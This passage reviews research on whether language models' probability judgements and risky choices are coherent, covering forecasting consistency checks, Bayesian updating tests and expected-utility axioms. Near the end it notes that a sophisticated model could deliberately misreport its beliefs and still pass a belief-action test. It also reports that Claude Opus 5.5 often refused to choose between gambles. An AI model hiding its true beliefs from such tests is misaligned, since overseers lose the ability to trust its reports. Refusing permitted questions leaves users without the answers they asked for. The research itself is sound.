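where p is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the pull. With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8p + 0.1, so a probability of 0.3 becomes 0.34 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.82. If the underlying probabilities are coherent, the 0.8p parts cancel in each sum. Each plus term still adds 0.1 and each minus term takes 0.1 away, which leaves an error of 0.1 for every surplus plus term.

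The pattern is weak evidence about how a model reaches its answers. As Zhu and Griffiths point out, someone who answered 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern, with errors of 0, 0.5 and 1. The models varied their answers, but a rival theory, in which random noise distorts each judgement, fits the results equally well. Larger models had smaller errors, but none of the four was fully coherent.

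### Ten checks for forecasters

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of a forecast about 2028, so coherence would be more useful if it predicted accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using questions that already had answers. They took 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All resolved in mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended. A language model combined these questions into logically related sets, and each forecaster answered every question in a set separately. The forecasters used eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

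Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

To measure inconsistency, they too calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee, but with a different kind of market. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. For an event and its negation, priced at p and q, the largest sure gain is

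−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

On the logarithmic measure, the rain forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 score about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for an inconsistency. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 have a total that is also 0.1 away from 1, and the linear program gives both pairs the same score of 0.05. The logarithmic measure gives the second pair about 0.057, more than five times the first pair's score. This reflects the view that an error of a few percentage points matters more near 0 or 1, where it can turn a one-in-a-hundred chance into one in seventeen.

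By this standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was inconsistent on more than half of the event-and-negation pairs. It failed about a quarter of the "and" checks, but any answer within a range passes an "and" check, so the lower failure rate doesn't mean the model was better at them.

The table gives the correlation between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The third column, which is not from the study, shows whether a forecaster could pass by answering 50 per cent to every question.

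| Check | What must hold | Always 50% passes? | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is in the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
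| Or | P(A or B) is in the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Total probability | The law of total probability | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | No | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Overall, consistent forecasters were more accurate, partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions, only a little below the figures for all ten checks together. The conditional check correlated with Brier scores much more strongly than the exam did on both sets. With ten checks and few forecasters, the highest correlation is probably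 somewhat inflated by luck.

On the news questions, the three checks that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50% have the three highest correlations. This is probably because an ill-informed model can pass the other seven by keeping its answers close to 50%, so passing them is weak evidence of knowledge. The website questions fit this explanation less well, because the "but" check had a low correlation there.

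*Latent Coherence* (2026) found a similar link in newer systems. It tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, using facts that the models had to infer from a text. The most incoherent model was about 4.5 times as incoherent as the least. Persistent incoherence on a question was a sign of error and was unrelated to how long the model reasoned.

### Why repairing the answers barely helps

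If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that asks GPT-4o mini a set of related questions, works out the coherent probabilities a bettor would use against the answers, and reports the corrected probability for the original question. The program became more consistent on the checks it used for correction, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

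This may seem to conflict with a theorem that Zhu and Griffiths cite, which says that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set closer to the truth. The rain forecasts show why the two are compatible. Changing 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 has this effect on the squared errors:

| | Error for "rain" | Error for "no rain" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains, original forecasts | 0.1600 | 0.2500 | 0.4100 |
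| It rains, corrected forecasts | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.4050 |
| It stays dry, original forecasts | 0.3600 | 0.2500 | 0.6100 |
| It stays dry, corrected forecasts | 0.3025 | 0.3025 | 0.6050 |

The total always falls, but only by 0.005. If it rains, the forecast for "rain" gets worse, so a program that reports only this forecast loses accuracy. The theorem guarantees a small gain across the whole set of questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the forecast for any particular question will improve.

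The effect seems to be stronger in the other direction. Andrews, Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions and found that it became more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, although the training did not reward consistency.

### Coherence and calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply: for example, if about 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance happen.

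Imagine a forecaster who says 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question and to its negation. The two answers always add up to 100 per cent, so no bettor can use them to guarantee a profit. Suppose she answers 100 questions about dramatic events, such as whether a government will fall this month, and only 20 of the events happen. Her forecasts were coherent but badly calibrated, because events she gave a 50 per cent chance happened only 20 per cent of the time.

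Counting the negations too hides the problem. Exactly one statement in each pair comes true, so 100 of the 200 statements are true and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated whatever happens. A calibration test should therefore count only one statement from each pair. Even if she were truly calibrated, her forecasts would not be useful, because she gives a near certainty and a remote possibility the same probability. Her probabilities are also coherent only for such pairs. In the three-party election, she would give the parties 50 per cent each, a total of 150 per cent.

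A calibrated forecaster can also be incoherent. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster is asked each evening whether it will rain tomorrow, and he always says 50 per cent. When asked whether it will stay dry, he says 0 or 100 per cent and is always right. Both series of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but each evening's two probabilities add up to 50 per cent before a wet day and 150 per cent before a dry one, instead of 100. A bettor could make a guaranteed 25 cents per dollar staked every day.

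### Betting against stock forecasts

Paleka and colleagues checked one rule at a time, whereas Andrews and Sarkar used the linear program to check every implication of a set of answers. Their questions were about stock returns, a subject on which related questions can be generated automatically. They drew 100 combinations of a stock and a date between August and December 2025. For each one, they showed a language model the stock's last 60 daily returns, without naming the stock, and asked about the next day's return.

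Possible returns were divided into four bins: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. Taken singly or in combination, these bins form 14 different events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model answered each question in a separate session, to four decimal places.

In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall and 0.3833 to a small rise, which sum to 0.7833 for a small move in either direction. When prompted for that combined probability directly, it gave 0.8167. At prices equal to these probabilities, a bettor who buys a third of a unit of a bet on each separate event and sells a third of a unit of a bet on the combined event makes a sure profit of 0.0111.

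The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which lost an average of 0.0021 per unit staked. Moving each of its answers by about a fifth of a percentage point would typically have made them coherent. Rounding could explain a loss of only 0.00005. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, which lost 0.1994. Making its 14 answers coherent would typically have required moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

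Incoherence thus varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. Much of this contrast may come from the subject, because tomorrow's return is hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who always gave that curve's probabilities would score about 0.205 on these 14 events. Knowledge could hardly improve on that score, and the models differed mainly in how far they were from it.

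The two rankings nevertheless agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is stronger than most of Paleka and colleagues' correlations, but some of the agreement may arise because the same errors lower a model's position in both rankings. When no model has much information, erratic probabilities in themselves make a model less accurate. Andrews and Sarkar also warn that some models' training data may include the days being forecast, which could affect their accuracy scores.

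Probability judgements were less coherent when the events had more logical connections. When the researchers showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks at once and added questions about both, such as whether both would fall sharply, the sure profit rose by 0.0024. Adding questions can raise this profit but never lower it, so the researchers also compared question sets of the same size. In the "linked" sets, unlike the others, the joint events added up to one of the single-stock events. The sure profit was higher in the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

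### Coffee, phone batteries and other irrelevant notes

GPT-OSS-120B's coherence also depended on the prompt. It improved when the prompt included a count of past returns in each bin. It got much worse when the prompt told the model to make this count itself and use it as a starting point. Adding the company's name to the prompt made coherence slightly worse, and adding a news headline made it much worse.

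Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant notes from the person asking. Most increased incoherence, by about tenfold in the worst cases. One of the most harmful was "my gut says the probability is around 70%", but even mentioning a phone battery at 70 per cent or a morning coffee had an effect.

A suggested number can cause incoherence because the same note comes with every question. Suppose a model would give an event a probability of 0.60 and its negation 0.40, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.70. The answers become 0.61 and 0.43, which sum to 1.04. The bettor profits even if a 70 per cent hunch is a sensible guide to the event, because it can't also be a sensible guide to the negation.

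Random variation explains little of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95 per cent of the time, and averaging the five improved coherence only modestly. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence. The model can produce coherent probabilities when given all the questions together, but most users ask only one and never see the contradiction. The researchers suggest training models to consider related events before answering, with the linear program as the reward. All the prompt experiments used the most coherent of the 15 models, and the others may respond differently.

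The method also works for forecasts that nobody can score yet. When GPT-OSS-120B was asked about the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, it lost between 0.0070 and 0.0080 per unit, more than three times its loss on the next day's return.

### What Bayes' rule requires of a change of mind

The tests so far compare probabilities stated on the same evidence. Bayes' rule adds a requirement about new evidence:

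P(A given evidence) = P(A) × P(evidence given A) / P(evidence)

Suppose a travel agent thinks a new customer is equally likely to care mostly about price or mostly about time. A price-minded customer would choose the cheap, slow flight with probability 0.9, and a time-minded one with probability 0.3. The agent therefore expects the customer to choose that flight with probability 0.6. If he does, the probability that he is price-minded rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75. If he doesn't, it falls to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.125.

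Before the customer chooses, the agent can average her two possible future probabilities, weighting each by its chance:

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5

A rational agent's present probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This is called the martingale property. An agent who expected to be more confident tomorrow, on average, would already have a reason to be more confident today.

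The average uses the agent's own probabilities, so a test based on real events partly measures whether her starting probabilities were accurate. If 90 per cent of customers are in fact price-minded, her probability will tend to rise, and an outsider who knows this can predict the rise, even though she has followed Bayes' rule each time.

### Asking a model the same question repeatedly

This problem does not arise when the model itself generates the new "evidence". In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck and colleagues used the martingale property to test whether language models learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would. They found violations in simple artificial tasks and concluded that the models do not, in general, learn this way. They kept the generated sequences short because a model with even a small chance of error at each step is bound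 to fail eventually.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the test with ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had the model answer the same question many times in one text and recorded its probabilities for each option. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.7 for option A, and answering A raises this to 0.75. To be consistent, it must lower the probability to about 0.58 on average after any other answer, because 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.583 = 0.7. It could also sensibly leave its probabilities unchanged, because its own earlier answers contain no new facts.

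Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. A steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, because the changes after particular answers could still be wrong.

The researchers found that they could reduce the drift by asking the question separately a few times and putting these "seed" answers into the prompt, or by training the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. The table shows Llama's results on three sets of questions. The first number in each cell is the percentage of correct answers, and the second is the calibration error, roughly the average gap between the model's confidence and its share of correct answers.

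| Questions | Asked once | Repeated, no seeds | Repeated, five seeds | After training, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TinyMMLU) | 61.2 / 0.246 | 46.0 / 0.176 | 61.2 / 0.128 | 62.3 / 0.123 |
| School science (AI2-ARC) | 80.5 / 0.125 | 62.6 / 0.162 | 80.7 / 0.126 | 81.5 / 0.194 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 78.0 / 0.107 | 50.0 / 0.127 | 78.0 / 0.197 | 78.0 / 0.114 |

Kim and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief. But without seeds, the model settled on answers that were much less accurate than its answer to a single question, which counts against this reading. Calibration didn't always improve either. Five seeds reduced the drift on common-sense questions but nearly doubled the calibration error. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but doesn't guarantee calibration.

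### Entrenched beliefs

A model can also change its mind while it reasons. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the direction of the change was predictable. They had a second language model read each piece of reasoning and estimate the probability it expressed at the start and at the end. Then they fitted a line through the results:

change in probability = β₁ × starting probability + β₀ + error

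A Bayesian's slope β₁ should be zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, the gap between an argument that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.2 grows, on average, from 0.6 to 0.66.

They found positive slopes across many models, prompts and subjects, including forecasts, debates about values and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. Forecasts were among the subjects most prone to entrenchment, and GPT-4o was among the most prone models.

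A positive slope can come from excessive initial caution as well as from stubbornness. Suppose that a forecaster initially gives 60 per cent to events of which 80 per cent happen and 40 per cent to events of which 20 per cent happen. As evidence arrives, the high probabilities will tend to rise and the low ones to fall, even if every step obeys Bayes' rule. But such a forecaster would also become more accurate, whereas He and colleagues found that more entrenchment went with less accurate forecasts. This makes stubbornness the better explanation, at least for forecasting.

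Measurement error biases the score in the opposite direction. If the second model's estimate of a starting probability is 5 points too high, the measured change will be 5 points too low. Noise therefore makes high probabilities seem to fall and low ones seem to rise, which can hide entrenchment or look like over-reaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to AI agents that run a series of experiments, and adds a correction for this error.

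*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how language models' beliefs about an opponent changed during a game with the changes that Bayes' rule would produce. The models approximately followed the rule at first, but less closely as the game went on.

### Teaching a model to update

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested belief updating through recommendations instead of stated probabilities. A language model acted as a flight-booking assistant for a simulated customer. In each of five rounds, it recommended one of three flights, then learned which one the customer wanted. The customer was one of 624 possible customers, each with a different set of preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time.

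For comparison, the researchers wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that starts with equal probabilities for all 624 customers and applies Bayes' rule after every choice. On new sets of flights, it picked the customer's favourite 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45 to 51 per cent, GPT-4.1 Mini from 40 to 42, and people from 39 to 47.

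A low score alone would not prove bad updating, because a model that updates perfectly can still start badly with unusual customers if it initially assumes that most customers want cheap flights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often do assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. A Bayesian would abandon that assumption as the customer kept choosing other flights, but most of the models barely improved after the first round. Giving them thirty rounds instead of five, or telling them to reason step by step, made no meaningful difference.

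The researchers then trained three small models on examples of good assistance. In one version, the examples came from an "oracle" that always recommended the right flight. In the other, they came from the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the oracle | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
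|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37, then 37 | 50, then 61 | 57, then 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36, then 38 | 48, then 62 | 57, then 75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37, then 37 | 43, then 53 | 55, then 68 |

Training models on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses worked better than training them on the right answers, which came from an oracle. In the first round, the oracle recommends a flight that nobody could have identified from the evidence, so a model that copies it learns little about how to use evidence. The Bayesian Assistant's guess always follows from what the customer has done so far. Models trained on these guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant about 80 per cent of the time.

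Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, had earlier made small models more coherent by training them on text they had generated themselves. Qiu and colleagues trained their models only on flights, but the models also gave better recommendations for hotels and for real products in an online shop, where the researchers could not easily have written a fully Bayesian program for the models to learn from.

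## Choices under risk and whether they match stated beliefs

A choice under risk depends on a belief about what will happen and a preference among the possible results. Expected utility theory combines the two, and testers can also check whether choices obey its axioms. Some tests give a language model all the probabilities, so it only has to choose. In others, the model states its own probabilities, and testers check whether its choices could follow from them.

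### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences among lotteries obey four axioms if and only if some utility function always gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility. In plain words, the axioms are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" is not an answer.
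- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who would refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk of death for any sum of money breaks this axiom.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which one the chooser prefers. Someone who would rather win a trip to Rome than a trip to Oslo should also prefer a 50 per cent chance of Rome to a 50 per cent chance of Oslo, if the consolation prize is the same.

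Independence is what makes expected utility a weighted sum. Each outcome adds its own utility times its own probability, whatever the other outcomes are.

### The Allais problem

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people answer in a way that breaks independence. The choices can be laid out as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
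|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, the certain million, over B. They then choose D over C, since D has the larger prize and its 10 per cent chance of winning seems much the same as C's 11 per cent.

Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A over B requires

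u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

Choosing D over C requires

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)

This is the opposite of the first result, so no utility function fits both choices. The reason is that the two choices differ only in the table's column for tickets 12 to 100, where A pays the same as B and C pays the same as D.

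Some people defend their answers by arguing that drawing ticket 1 would hurt more after turning down a certain million than in the second choice, where they would probably have won nothing anyway. If "nothing, with regret" counts as a separate outcome with its own utility, the contradiction disappears. But a tester who accepts every such redescription can explain away any violation of independence, so the tester has to decide in advance which outcomes count as the same.

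### Why caution is not a contradiction

Choosing A is not a mistake in itself, although B pays $390,000 more on average. If u(0) is 0, both choices depend only on whether $5 million has more than 1.1 times the utility of $1 million. Someone for whom $5 million has twice the utility should choose B and D. A very risk-averse person, for whom it has only 1.05 times the utility, should choose A and C, and would be consistent in doing so.

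Economists measure risk aversion with a gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser likes exactly as much as the gamble. Suppose someone whose utility is the square root of the number of tokens is offered an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which pays 10 on average. The gamble's expected utility is ½ × √20, or about 2.24, which is also the utility of 5 tokens for certain. This person would accept half the average payout to avoid the risk, and still satisfies all four axioms.

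Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida compared language models in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separating how dangerous a model rates a situation from how much risk it then takes. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone in wind, sorted emergency patients by urgency and invested money. In each task they first rated the risk and then chose an action on a five-point scale from cautious to bold. The researchers fitted a curve of action against rated risk. A model that acts more boldly at the same rated risk has a higher curve.

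Most of the models made consistent choices. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar risk ratings, it chose the same level of action 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.3 per cent for Grok 4. Five of the six models also ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Including it lowers the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others from 1 to 0.33, so the evidence for a general risk attitude comes from only five models.

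These results don't make any of the models irrational. Even Grok 4's reversal doesn't break any axiom, because a crashed drone, an untreated patient and a lost investment are different outcomes, and a utility function can assign them any values. A model's risk attitude still matters, because it may not suit the user. According to the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026), a related paper by the group found that training on human feedback changes models' risk attitudes significantly, and that people often misjudge how much risk a model will take.

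Newer models also tend to be less averse to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models the 20-token gamble against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. Because the amounts rose one token at a time, a model that chose only by average payoff would have a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, with a certainty equivalent of 7.98 when the tokens were for a person, 9.10 when they were for itself and 9.48 when they were for another AI. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 9.50 in all three cases.

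The researchers suggest that newer models simply calculate the average payout. They found that early models came closer to 9.5 when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when the gambles used dollars instead of tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk at an average payout of $10 but accepted about 8 per cent less than the average at $10 million. All the gambles also had even odds, so they are a weak test of independence, which the Allais problem tests by changing the probabilities.

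### Turning the axioms into prompts

*Sparks of Rationality* tested all four axioms directly. Tak and colleagues gave several families of language models, with reasoning on and off, questions like these:

| Axiom | What the model had to choose between | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked again with the options swapped | Calling the options incomparable, or changing the answer |
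| Transitivity | Each pair from a set of three, such as lying to save a life, telling a truth that costs a life, and staying silent so that someone dies | A circle |
| Continuity | $20, or a chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with the chance rising from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 | Switching between the options more than once |
| Independence | Two lotteries, then the same two with a third lottery mixed into both | Reversing the preference |

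Models across families and sizes satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. Models that answered without reasoning often failed even basic requirements, and the researchers did not estimate utilities for them. The researchers did most of their later work with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba.

The continuity test is weaker than its name suggests. It detects erratic switching, but a chooser can violate the axiom without switching erratically. Someone who takes the $20 whenever the chance of winning $30 is 95 per cent or lower, and takes the lottery only when $30 is certain, switches once and passes. Yet this person may be refusing any risk of ending up with $10, however small, which would violate the axiom. As Andrews points out, no finite set of choices can contradict a continuity axiom.

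The independence prompts told the model to maximise its money. A model that follows this instruction and calculates correctly satisfies independence automatically. In the printed example, one option gives a 67 per cent chance of $30 and the other a 67 per cent chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. The first is at least as good whatever happens, so the choice doesn't depend on attitude to risk. In the Allais problem, each option is better than its alternative on some tickets, so a model could score perfectly on questions like the printed one and still choose A and D.

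The researchers gave the instruction because the tests need a clear initial preference, which models don't always have. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between $20 and $30 without the instruction, it wrote several paragraphs on whether it should answer "Indifferent" because it could not receive money. It then chose the $30.

In later tasks without the instruction, reasoning models still tended to maximise the average payout. Qwen3-4B switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average became higher. This may explain much of the gain from reasoning, since anyone who always picks the higher average satisfies the axioms. However, prompting the model to act afraid was enough to make it much more averse to risk, and it almost never gambled. Its choices on these gambles were not necessarily inconsistent, because the gambles paid at most about 15 per cent more than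 the sure sum on average, and refusing them all is compatible with expected utility.

Mikaelson and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. A refusal would probably count as a violation of completeness in a test like this one, although there may be good reasons for it.

### Ambiguity aversion

The four axioms apply to lotteries with stated probabilities. When the probabilities aren't stated, economists use a broader theory called subjective expected utility, in which the chooser supplies them. A person is averse to ambiguity if they prefer known odds to unknown ones even when the unknown odds are no worse on average.

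Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to choose between two bets with the same prize, one with a known 50 per cent chance of winning and the other with an unknown chance. The model showed near-complete ambiguity aversion, even though reasoning had made it almost risk-neutral when the odds were known.

A single choice of this kind breaks no rule, because the model may believe that the unknown chance is below 50 per cent. Such a belief can't explain why the four models that Bini and colleagues tested on Ellsberg's two urns chose the known urn for both colours.

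A cautious chooser might still have good reasons for answering this way. Suppose she thinks that the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, and judges each bet by its worst case. A $20 bet on red from that urn is then worth $6, and so is a bet on black, while either bet on the known urn is worth $10. She chooses the known urn both times, following a single rule that economists call maxmin expected utility. Andrews notes that some people may want an AI system to be averse to ambiguity when it faces real uncertainty. A tester who agrees needs a weaker standard than subjective expected utility, and economists have developed tests for several such standards.

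### Asking for a probability and watching the choice

If a model states its own probabilities, a tester can check whether its choices follow from them. Suppose a model decides which patients should have a test for kidney disease, and missing a sick patient is r times as bad as testing a healthy one. Testing has the higher expected utility when

probability of disease × r > probability of no disease × 1

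which means that the probability of disease is above 1/(r + 1). If missing a patient is twice as bad, the threshold is one third. The tester doesn't need to know r. A model that tests patients at 20 per cent but not at 50 per cent has no fixed threshold, so no value of r can explain its decisions.

Language models choose partly at random, so this check has to allow for noise. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, a 2026 study of medical diagnosis, describes conditions under which a model's reported probabilities can't be the true beliefs of any rational agent. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which appears to be a version of the same study, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive two such conditions, assuming only that the agent has fixed utilities and is more likely to choose actions with higher expected utility.

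One condition is that the model's choice must not reflect information about the patient that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. It diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, 20 of whom are ill, and clears the other 60, 10 of whom are ill. The patients it diagnosed were three times as likely to be ill as those it cleared, so it must have used information that the 30 per cent did not reflect. No set of utilities can explain this, because if the model really believed 30 per cent in every case, each action would have the same expected utility for all 100 patients. Any differences in its choices would then be random and unrelated to which patients were ill.

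The other condition is that choices must shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. With several possible actions, the researchers use an index:

index at probability p = sum over actions of (share of choices at p × d)

Here d is how much better an action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. At least one set of values of d must make the index rise with the stated probability p, and a linear program searches for one. Suppose a model never defers, and diagnoses disease in 10 per cent of the patients it considers low risk, 60 per cent of those it considers medium risk and 20 per cent of those it considers high risk. No values of d make the index rise across all three groups, so the model's stated probabilities can't be guiding its choices.

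Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some near-rational chooser who believed the stated probabilities would behave the same way as the model. This doesn't prove that the model believes those probabilities. As they point out, a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still meet both conditions.

One study tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times. The models estimated the probability of the condition in one conversation and chose in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

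All 16 combinations of model and task violated the first condition, but often only slightly. To measure the size of the violations, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the model's choice together. Adding the choice reduced the prediction error by an average of about 5 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15 per cent for Llama. The models did better on the second condition. The index clearly rose in nine combinations, and in six the results were compatible with a flat or rising index. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition. A model that did well on these tests could still state probabilities that were inconsistent with one another.

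Failing the first condition doesn't necessarily mean that a model hides its beliefs. A model might round 27 and 33 per cent to 30 but still treat the two patients differently. It might also form a slightly different belief in each conversation, and Smolin and Wilder (2026) found evidence of this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning the model had written. Because Yamin and colleagues used separate conversations, a model couldn't adjust its choice to match a number it had just stated, but this separation may also make its beliefs and choices look less connected than they are.

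Smolin and Wilder assumed that each of a model's answers reflects its belief only roughly. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for probabilities and others for decisions. They then inferred one number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

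For the most capable models, ranking pairs of cases by this single number gave the correct order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This worked much less well for weaker models. When one of the best models was asked for a probability, that answer had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. The strongest models also used decision thresholds close to those in their instructions, while weaker ones often required a higher probability when the same decision was described as a bet.

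*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reached a similar result about models' beliefs in their own abilities. When models decided whether to accept contracts, their choices were approximately rational given their stated chances of success. The utility functions the researchers fitted to those choices all rose with wealth, as they should.

### One belief and one utility function

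The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a way to test beliefs and preferences together without asking for any probabilities. The chooser receives a budget and buys claims that each pay $1 if a particular event happens. Prices and budgets change from round to round, as in the tests of choices under a budget. In this example, one claim pays if it rains and the other if it stays dry:

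| Round | Budget | Price of rain claim | Price of dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 | $0.60 | $0.40 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | $12 | $0.40 | $0.60 | 9 | 14 |

These purchases satisfy GARP. The second bundle would have cost $11 in round 1, which was more than the budget, so the buyer may prefer it to the first. But no single belief about the weather fits both rounds if extra money matters less to someone who already has more. In round 1, the buyer would end up with more money if it rained than if it stayed dry, so an extra dollar in the rain is worth no more to them than an extra dollar in dry weather. Yet the buyer paid one and a half times as much for it, so they must think rain is at least one and a half times as likely, a probability of at least 60 per cent. By the same reasoning, the buyer must think in round 2 that dry weather has a probability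 of at least 60 per cent.

Echenique and Saito's general condition extends this argument to any number of events and rounds. The tester lists pairs of payoffs from the purchases, with the larger payoff first in each pair. Each event must appear as often in first place as in second, and so must each round. For each pair, the tester divides the price of the first claim by the price of the second, then multiplies these ratios together. The condition requires the product to be at most 1 for every such list.

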